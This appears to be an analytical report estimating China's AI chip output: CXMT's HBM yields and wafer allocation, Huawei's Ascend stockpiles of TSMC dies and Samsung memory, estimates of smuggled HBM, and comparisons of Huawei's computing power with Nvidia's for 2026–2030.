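The 35% comes from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study by Wang, Xie and Patel published in June 2026. They model CXMT's eight-die HBM3 with a 35% die yield and a 70% stacking yield, or about 25% overall. They call stacking the major obstacle, but by their own figures CXMT loses far more before stacking begins. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements. A 70% stacking yield implies that about 95.6% of joints work. At the same rate, only 59% of 12-die stacks would work.

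Equipment is less of an obstacle here than in lithography. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it feared tighter American restrictions. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that it could still buy tools from Japanese suppliers for making the vertical connections. Export controls cover the best bonding machines, but older ones also work if the factory runs them more slowly.

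### CXMT starts production with most stacks failing

At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon were testing it. By then, the three big foreign makers were already mass-producing the next generation, HBM4.

In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT would start limited production of AI memory within two months, even though only 20–30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Popa (2026) adds in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another designed to raise the yield.

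At a 25% yield, each working stack uses 2.8 times as much silicon as at 70%. CXMT can still sell its stacks because buyers have few alternatives. Foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

Morgan Stanley believes CXMT began mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026). Two days before Morgan Stanley's estimate, Nomura had put the yield at about 25%.

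| Estimate | Product | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June | HBM3, 8 dies | About 25% |
| Reuters's sources, October | HBM3E | 20–30% |
| Nomura, 3 December | HBM, after final test | About 25% |
| Morgan Stanley, 5 December | HBM3E | About 40% |

Nomura's figure covers everything up to the final test, but Morgan Stanley's may leave out some of the later losses, so the two may not be comparable. If 40% of dies work and 70% of stacks then survive, the overall yield is 28%, close to the other estimates. The three lower figures may not be fully independent, but 25% still looks like the safer estimate for late 2026.

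A 40% yield would also be a respectable start. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10–20% when they began mass production of HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes its yields, but the industry now puts both at about 70%, a rise that took roughly two years. According to Morgan Stanley, CXMT aims for 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027, which would be very fast for a company that has never made HBM in volume.

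The word "mass" may also be misleading. Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. This need not contradict Morgan Stanley, because a production line that opens in November delivers very little that month. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag, the first finished AI chips would be ready in about April. The 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai where CXMT plans to stack and package HBM has also been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

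### Huawei's own brand and XMC

Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. The memory in the 950DT, which Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0, delivers about 1 terabyte a second per stack, roughly four-fifths of the speed of the fastest standard HBM3E. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design outside the industry standards, which could explain how a new HBM maker reaches that speed. The DRAM dies could be CXMT's, or foreign dies that were stockpiled or smuggled, and it would probably take a teardown to find out. If CXMT makes them, the estimates of its output already include them, so they should not be added again.

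XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, is another possible source. It makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJSemi packages them. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues described the two companies' capacity as suitable for research and said they planned to expand it. Both companies are on the Entity List. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei.

### How many wafers will CXMT give up?

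CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity, but it uses almost all of it for ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues forecast how much will go to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | Wafers for HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The forecast depends on politics as well as engineering. At CXMT, a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and during the current shortage those bits also earn higher margins. CXMT's share prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push the company to make it anyway, which seems reasonable given Beijing's aims, although CXMT will give up profit it could have made on ordinary DRAM.

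Wccftech cites a South Korean report that CXMT plans to devote about 60,000 wafers, or 20% of its output, to HBM3. That is twice the SemiAnalysis figure for the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis has been too optimistic before. In August 2025 its analysts expected CXMT's capacity for making the vertical connections to match Micron's by the end of that year.

### From wafers to finished chips in 2027

With a five-month lag, AI chips finished in 2027 use memory wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027. If capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures above, CXMT starts about 385,000 HBM wafers in that period. Multiplying 55,000 by twelve would give 660,000, which is over 70% too high.

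| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 385,000 | Wang and colleagues' forecast, with Epoch AI's lag |
| Dies per wafer | 417 | Assumed, for a 150 mm² die |
| Dies that work | 35% | Wang and colleagues' model for HBM3 |
| Dies per stack | 8 | Epoch AI, for the 96 GB version of the 950DT |
| Stacks that work | 70% | Wang and colleagues' model for HBM3 |
| Stacks per chip | 4 | Epoch AI |
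| Finished packages that work | 80% | Epoch AI's figure for earlier Ascend chips |

The die size assumes that CXMT matches the density of SK Hynix's HBM3. Each of the eight dies in a 24-gigabyte stack holds 24 gigabits, and 24 ÷ 0.16 = 150 square millimetres. The rest is multiplication:

*385,000 × 417 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 4.9 million stacks*

*4.9 million ÷ 4 × 0.80 ≈ 980,000 chips*

Epoch AI expects Huawei to get 70% of CXMT's HBM in 2027, down from 75% in 2026, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others want it too. Huawei's share would be enough for about 690,000 chips, and XMC might supply enough for another 100,000.

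The same method gives an estimate of about 230,000 chips for Huawei in 2026, assuming that CXMT's HBM capacity grew steadily from zero during 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 240,000. The agreement shows that the inputs are similar. Both estimates now look high because CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its HBM3 supply in June, and chips that use HBM3E wafers started in August would not be ready until about January 2027.

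The result for 2027 is sensitive to several of the inputs:

| Change to the calculation | Chips in 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 980,000 |
| Overall stack yield of 20% | 800,000 |
| Overall stack yield of 40% | 1.6 million |
| Dies 10% larger | 890,000 |
| 12-die stacks, as in the 144 GB version, with the same loss per joint | 550,000 |
| Wafer growth six months late | 600,000 |

A six-month delay reduces chip output by about as much as a drop in yield from 25% to 15%. The Shanghai plant is already about six months behind schedule, although CXMT can have other companies stack some of its memory.

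Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. That is close to the result here, but the bank seems to use different assumptions. At an overall yield of 40%, the memory for 800,000 of the smaller 950DTs would take only about 16,000 wafers a month, half the average in this calculation. The bank must expect fewer wafers, more memory per chip, or losses that its 40% yield excludes. It also estimates that more than 80% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2027 will have no Chinese HBM.

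At the yields above, a CXMT wafer holds enough memory for about three 950DTs before packaging losses, while a SMIC wafer holds enough logic for 14 to 25, if 20–35% of its dies work. In 2026, SMIC would need only 1,100 to 2,000 wafers a month to use all of CXMT's HBM. Its usable advanced capacity was probably near 20,000 wafers a month, so memory was clearly the tighter limit for chips that need HBM, even after some of that capacity went to phones.

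For 2027, the same calculation gives 4,100 to 7,200 logic wafers a month, roughly as many as all of Huawei's Ascend 950s needed in 2026. Huawei also needs logic dies for chips without HBM, so the two limits could be close by then. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the tighter limit through 2028.

### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei works around the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT but 128 gigabytes of slower memory. Huawei has not said exactly what that memory is, but Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made a lot of LPDDR but very little HBM. Alternatively, CXMT could have designed a memory between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei.

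This choice saves silicon. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, the 128 GB of memory in a 950PR takes less than half as much wafer as the 96 GB in a 950DT (128 ÷ 3 ÷ 96 ≈ 0.44). Ordinary DRAM also avoids the losses from stacking HBM.

The drawback is that the 950PR's memory has half the bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C's and 40% of the 950DT's. In the example of a model that reads 80 gigabytes per token, five 950PRs would write only as fast as two 950DTs. Huawei therefore aims the chip at reading prompts, where slow memory matters less. A data centre can process a prompt on a 950PR and send the resulting cache to a 950DT, which writes the answer. But this adds network traffic, and the operator has to guess how many of each chip it will need. If users want long answers to short questions, the 950PRs will sit idle while the 950DTs finish writing.

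Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, or for training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Their claim seems too broad for serving, since AI agents do a lot of reading of long documents and code. Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, and Epoch AI suspects that American labs may also use it to process prompts. Their argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, because it requires the model to write so much.

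Huawei does not seem to want to repeat the compromise. Its plans through 2029 all rely on faster memory, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is supposed to have 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 3.6 times that of the 950DT. Those plans depend on suppliers that, in late 2026, were still discarding most of the HBM they made.

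## How much of China's output came from stockpiles, and when do they run out?

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. No Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, so nearly all of the HBM in those chips was foreign. Many of the logic dies were also foreign.

A stockpile like this makes output figures hard to interpret. Suppose a country can make enough memory for 100,000 chips a year, and that this capacity grows by half each year. It also holds foreign memory for 300,000 chips, which it uses up evenly over two years:

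| Year | Chips with its own memory | Chips with stockpiled memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 225,000 | 0 | 225,000 |

In year 2 the country ships twice as many chips as its own factories could support. In year 3 shipments fall by a quarter, even though those factories have grown as fast as before. Anyone who looks only at total shipments will overestimate the country's industry in year 2 and underestimate its progress in year 3.

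### 2.9 million dies from TSMC

American rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but TSMC made a chip for the Chinese designer Sophgo that matched one found in Huawei's Ascend 910B. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million of these dies and that they probably ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025). The US Commerce Department was investigating, and TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent about $500 million on TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024, so the penalty could be twice the value of the sales.

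The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. According to SemiAnalysis, 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs together:

*800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2.9 million*

This assumes that every package works. If only 80% do, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, the same dies yield a fifth fewer working chips.

SMIC would have struggled to make this many dies itself. At the illustrative defect density used earlier for its 7-nanometre process, each wafer yields about 14 working dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take around 200,000 wafers. That is about 17,000 wafers a month for a year, or nearly all the advanced-wafer capacity that China seems to have had in early 2026.

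### 13 million stacks of memory

The second stockpile is HBM. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and in those four weeks Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the stockpile.

Patel and colleagues blame the American government and press for signalling the controls months in advance. Samsung also had a strong motive to sell, because it had failed to win orders for the leading Western AI chips.

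A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives Patel and colleagues' figure of about 1.6 million chips. Huawei could make that many only if it got every stack, used none for other products and lost no packages.

The Canadian firm TechInsights found physical evidence of both stockpiles when it took apart several 910Cs. It concluded that TSMC had made the dies, as reported in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and came from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, and Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made some of the dies. But the use of HBM2E suggests that the memory came from the stockpile, because Epoch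 AI believes most of the stockpile was HBM2E, and a buyer of newly smuggled memory would probably have wanted something faster.

### How much memory was left at the start of 2026?

Epoch AI estimates the remaining memory by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes (GB) and assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

*13 million × 0.80 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB*

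In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Since 20% of packages failed and took their memory with them, the finished chips have to be divided by 0.80:

*300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 0.80 = 24 million GB*

*610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.80 ≈ 98 million GB*

That leaves about 45 million GB, which is enough for another 280,000 chips after the same packaging losses:

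*45 million GB × 0.80 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000*

The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in the inputs change it a lot. Both of Epoch AI's 80% figures are assumptions, and neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish the actual figures.

To turn the remainder into a date, we also need to know how fast Huawei uses memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends in 2025. If the others were all 910Bs, with half as much memory each, Huawei used enough for the equivalent of about 60,000 910Cs a month. The table shows how many 910Cs the remaining stockpile could support from January 2026, and the month in which it would run out at that pace:

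| Huawei's share of the stacks | 70% of packages work | 80% work | 90% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 (January) | 150,000 (March) | 264,000 (May) |
| 80% | 150,000 (March) | 280,000 (May) | 410,000 (July) |
| 90% | 264,000 (May) | 410,000 (July) | 556,000 (October) |

The stockpile runs out before the end of 2026 under every combination in the table. Its original size matters about as much as the other two inputs. Each million stacks added to or subtracted from that size changes the remainder by 80,000 chips, or about six weeks of production.

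Huawei could also have made the stockpile last longer by producing 910Cs more slowly. At half the pace of 2025, 280,000 chips would last until October and 410,000 until early 2027. But AI chips were so scarce in China that Huawei had little reason to hold finished products back.

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026 is higher, at 430,000 910Cs, because it thinks some chips made in 2025 used smuggled memory, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. At 60,000 a month, 430,000 would last until early August. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), a report from the end of August, fits that estimate, although "sold out" could also mean that customers had ordered everything Huawei still planned to make.

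### SemiAnalysis's forecasts a year later

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the TSMC dies would run out by June 2026. They expected an HBM shortage by the end of 2025, as foreign memory ran out.

Nobody outside Huawei has reported when it used the last TSMC die, but a rough calculation supports the forecast. Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies, including those lost in packaging. If SMIC added the 600,000 to 650,000 large dies that JP Morgan expected in 2025, Huawei would have started 2026 with 0.7 to 1.1 million dies left from the two foundries combined. Production of the 910C was using about 150,000 a month, so the remaining dies would have lasted until between late May and early August.

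SemiAnalysis's own forecast for SMIC in 2025 was much higher, at about 2.5 million dies. If that forecast was right, Huawei had well over a year's supply, and some dies must have been waiting for memory. Either way, running out of TSMC dies probably did not cause a sudden drop in output.

The forecast of when the memory would run out seems to have been several months too early. Much of the difference comes from how many of the chips made in 2024 are assumed to have used the stockpile. If all 507,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted that year were 910Bs and drew on the 13 million stacks, Epoch AI's method leaves enough memory for only about 60,000 910Cs at the end of 2025. Of the 2024 chips, Epoch AI subtracts memory only for those made late in the year. This seems more reasonable, because most of the stacks arrived in the last few months of 2024 and chips finished earlier must have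 used other memory.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, but half of them are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. The other 750,000 include chips with foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues were therefore right about the shortage but underestimated Huawei's ability to design chips that don't need HBM.

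### What the stockpile contributed in 2026

The share of Huawei's output that depended on foreign memory can be calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. Converting these to H100-equivalents (H100e) accounts for differences in computing power between the chips. On paper, a 910C provides about 0.8 H100e, and the newer but smaller Ascend 950 about 0.5.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
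|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the total by number, but 43% by computing power. Both shares would be higher if Huawei's own-brand HBM turned out to contain foreign dies.

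Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei has to replace 340,000 H100e a year to keep its output level. The previous section's calculation suggested that CXMT and XMC could supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 790,000 950DTs in 2027, or 550,000 more than in 2026. The extra chips would add only about 280,000 H100e, so China's HBM output for Huawei could more than triple without making up for the lost 910Cs. Huawei could still increase its total by making more 950PRs. The more powerful Ascend 960 is due in late 2027, probably too late to affect that year's figures much.

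### Smuggled memory

Smuggling could fill part of this gap, and unlike the stockpile it can continue from year to year. Huawei seems to be counting on it. The Information reported that Huawei has told some customers the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves (summarised in Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

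There is no direct measure of how much HBM is smuggled, so Epoch AI infers an amount from the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that analysts allege were involved. It treats revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. This gives the 150,000 chips' worth of memory mentioned above for 2025, and enough for 80,000 950DTs for 2026. Working backwards from these estimates with the same 80% packaging yield gives about $450 million of smuggled sales in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

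Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". A distributor's revenue can rise for ordinary reasons, such as the worldwide surge in memory prices in 2026. Patel and colleagues, who made the allegation, believed by September 2025 that this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. Other sellers may have taken over, and the estimate would not include their sales.

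The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may also be too low. A broker in Shenzhen was charging about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E by November 2026, and told The Information that it had cost "several hundred dollars" a year earlier. At the assumed price, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits only the earlier figure. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte in 2026, the same revenue would cover memory for only about 27,000 950DTs. Some smuggled memory also arrives cracked or warped, so even an accurate count of purchases would overstate the number of chips.

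The 2025 part of the estimate may count some memory twice. Patel and colleagues' total of 13 million stacks includes "other providers and methods of shipment", and if some of those stacks arrived after the controls took effect, Epoch AI has counted them in both the stockpile and the smuggled flow. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei used it in 910Cs, but TechInsights found HBM2E in its samples. Without the extra 150,000 chips, the estimate for 2026 falls back to 280,000 910Cs, and the stockpile runs out in May instead of August.

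American enforcement has so far added little information. In a joint statement on an investigation involving Nvidia chips, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that six investigations had led to charges against 17 people for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, but they did not mention HBM. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that The Information's account also relies heavily on anonymous dealers and reports no volumes or seizures.

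Prices are probably the best clue to how much memory is being smuggled. After the price rises of September 2026, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The rise is weak evidence about the stockpile, whose 16 GB stacks do not fit the 950DT. But at $4,000 each, the card's four stacks would cost $16,000, more than 40% of its price. The worldwide shortage explains part of the stacks' price, but buyers would hardly pay ten times as much for them as a year earlier if smugglers could bring in anything close to the amount China wants.

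## How does China's yearly output compare with America's?

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with the help of stockpiled and smuggled memory. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
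| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5,900,000 | 3.9 on average | 23,000,000 |

Nvidia makes almost four times as many chips, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful. Multiplying the two gives the whole gap:

*(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 26*

At the most favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches 6%.

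Shipment data from the first half of 2026 support the total of 1.5 million. The market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China between January and June, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's output has been growing within each year, so doubling that figure, which gives 1.1 million, probably understates the full-year total. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the increase over the first half of 2025 at 86%, which implies that about 308,000 chips shipped then. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 for all of 2025, so about 38% of them shipped in the first half. The same split in 2026 would give almost exactly 1.5 million. The match is partly luck, since IDC and SemiAnalysis may not count the same things, but a total far from 1.5 million would be surprising. The Wall Street Journal also reported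 that Huawei expects to ship that many.

### With only Chinese-made HBM

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make if it got high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 it could make 240,000 950DTs, or about 120,000 H100e, roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028 it could make just under a million H100e, or about 1%.

This case leaves out the 750,000 950PRs, although their memory and logic dies are probably Chinese too. Adding them brings the total to 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e, which is 2.2% of Nvidia's output. This total is a fairer measure of what Chinese factories could already make in 2026. The HBM-only case is more useful for later years, because Huawei plans to use faster memory in all the chips that follow.

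Epoch AI splits the gap in the HBM-only case into two factors: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has after production losses, and how much more computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte.

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Its advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | About 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | About 100× |

The memory factor shrinks because CXMT starts with almost no HBM capacity and, in the forecast that Epoch AI uses, expands it twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's share of the world's HBM to fall from 52% to 44% as other companies compete for it.

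Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will mainly make the Rubin Ultra, a chip with 9 to 18 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's chip that year. The memory shortage is also leading Nvidia to put less memory on each chip, which further raises computing power per gigabyte.

If Huawei somehow got as much usable memory as Nvidia in 2026, the gap in yearly output would fall from about 200× to 2.7×. In 2028, the same amount of memory would still leave a gap of 9×.

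The ninefold figure is uncertain. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, more recent ones suggest as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. If memory is what limits Nvidia's production, and the chip had 512 gigabytes and the same arithmetic speed, Nvidia could make only half as many chips, and the total gap in 2028 would be about 50× instead of 100×. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip to make more of them, but only if SMIC could supply the extra logic dies.

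### Why other estimates differ

The table uses Epoch AI's ratings to convert other estimates to H100e, on the assumption that the 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's estimate were all 910Cs. The last column gives each source's own comparison with Nvidia, if there is one.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all of China | 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 | None given |
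| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 | Under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2025 | 800,000 | 640,000 | About 5% |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 580,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | None given |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | About 2% |
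| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2026 | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 | About 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2027 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | About 2% |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, mostly because of foreign parts. The Commerce Department's June 2025 figure is too low to cover everything Huawei shipped, since IDC's data show more than 300,000 chips in the first six months. It may cover only chips with logic dies made in China. JP Morgan's forecast for Chinese-made dies that year would have been enough for about 250,000 910Cs after packaging losses. McGuire's median case also looks too low in hindsight, because it would have left fewer than 100,000 chips for the second half of the year. The case McGuire called aggressive was close to what happened.

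Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support a similar number of chips in 2026, but Epoch AI's total has only about half the computing power. Patel and colleagues assumed that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks and that Huawei would put eight on each 910C. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses newer memory in the 950DT, which needs only four stacks but has less computing power than the 910C.

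McGuire's aggressive case for 2026 gives Huawei almost 50% more computing power than Epoch AI's estimate does, but both put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's total because McGuire's figure for Nvidia is also higher. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips, compared with Epoch AI's 5.9 million, and that they would be more powerful on average. According to McGuire, Nvidia's best chip in 2025 was about five times as powerful as a 910C, which would make it worth about 4 H100e. Epoch AI's average for Nvidia's 2026 chips is 3.9 H100e, although that mix includes a newer generation.

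McGuire's and Epoch AI's forecasts of Nvidia's output differ even more for 2027. McGuire's shares for that year imply that Nvidia will make roughly 100 million H100e, a level Epoch AI does not expect until 2028. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would release a new chip every year and that it would immediately account for a fifth of production. Reports have since suggested that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed until 2028.

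Chinese chip designs can gain share in China's own market because fewer foreign chips arrive, so forecasts of that share don't measure growth in the country's computing power. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that Chinese designs will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 66% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an even higher forecast. By IDC's count, Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in a year to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, a loss of about 530,000. Huawei's rose by about 264,000, half as many. Huawei's market share therefore grew much faster than China's supply of computing power.

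TrendForce's figure may also prove too high. It implies a foreign share of 21% for the whole year, but IDC gives Nvidia alone 34% in the first half. The two shares may not be comparable, since TrendForce measures servers and IDC counts chips. If they are, the foreign share would have to fall sharply in the second half for TrendForce's figure to hold.

### How far could better assumptions move the result?

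Memory is the scarcest part, so a natural test is to assume that Huawei has as much as it wants. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could then make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. But their estimate rests on their optimistic view of SMIC's capacity. China's usable 7-nanometre capacity in early 2026 was probably closer to 20,000 wafers a month. Suppose every one of those wafers had gone to the Ascend 950, with none for phones or for other AI chip designers, and that 35% of dies and 80% of packages worked:

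*20,000 × 12 wafers × 25 chips × 0.80 × 0.505 H100e ≈ 2.4 million H100e*

With unlimited memory, Huawei would have reached about 10% of Nvidia's output in 2026 before running short of logic dies.

Epoch AI also tests a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers implausible. At the $4,000 a stack that a Shenzhen broker was charging in November 2026, the same memory would cost about eleven times as much. Huawei would also need around 90,000 logic wafers a month at the yields above, more than four times the capacity of early 2026.

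In its most optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. This would be 18 times the HBM capacity expected at the end of 2026. Other forecasts put China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 at no more than 1.4 million wafers a month. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

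Comparing Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's 2028 output gives Huawei two extra years. If Nvidia's output grew by 50% a year after 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 would be only 5–8%. The calculation also depends on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have eight times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the 950, in line with Huawei's pattern of doubling performance each generation. Unless SMIC's process improves a lot, making that many chips would take 100,000 to 150,000 logic wafers a month. China's reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers would only just meet the low end of that range.

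Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. In the case with only Chinese HBM, its total bandwidth output is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with 0.5% and 1% for arithmetic. Each gigabyte of memory in an Ascend chip supplied slightly more bandwidth than one in Nvidia's 2026 chips, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have nearly three times as much bandwidth per gigabyte by 2028.

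The same figures imply that all 1.5 million Huawei chips together have about 3.9 million terabytes a second of bandwidth, just under 6% of the roughly 68 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Measuring by bandwidth rather than computing power raises Huawei's percentage by about half, which is far too little to change the comparison. Huawei's weaker software puts it further behind.

### Other companies on both sides

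Huawei is not China's only designer of AI chips, and Nvidia is not America's. IDC gives the following shares of shipments in China in the first half of 2026, out of a total of about 2 million chips:

| Supplier | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

The four smaller Chinese companies named here shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, Chinese designers would together produce about 1.5 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that China produces, which would put the total at 1.1 million. Even if every chip in the "others" row were Chinese and as powerful as Huawei's average chip, the total would be only 2.1 million, or 9% of Nvidia's output.

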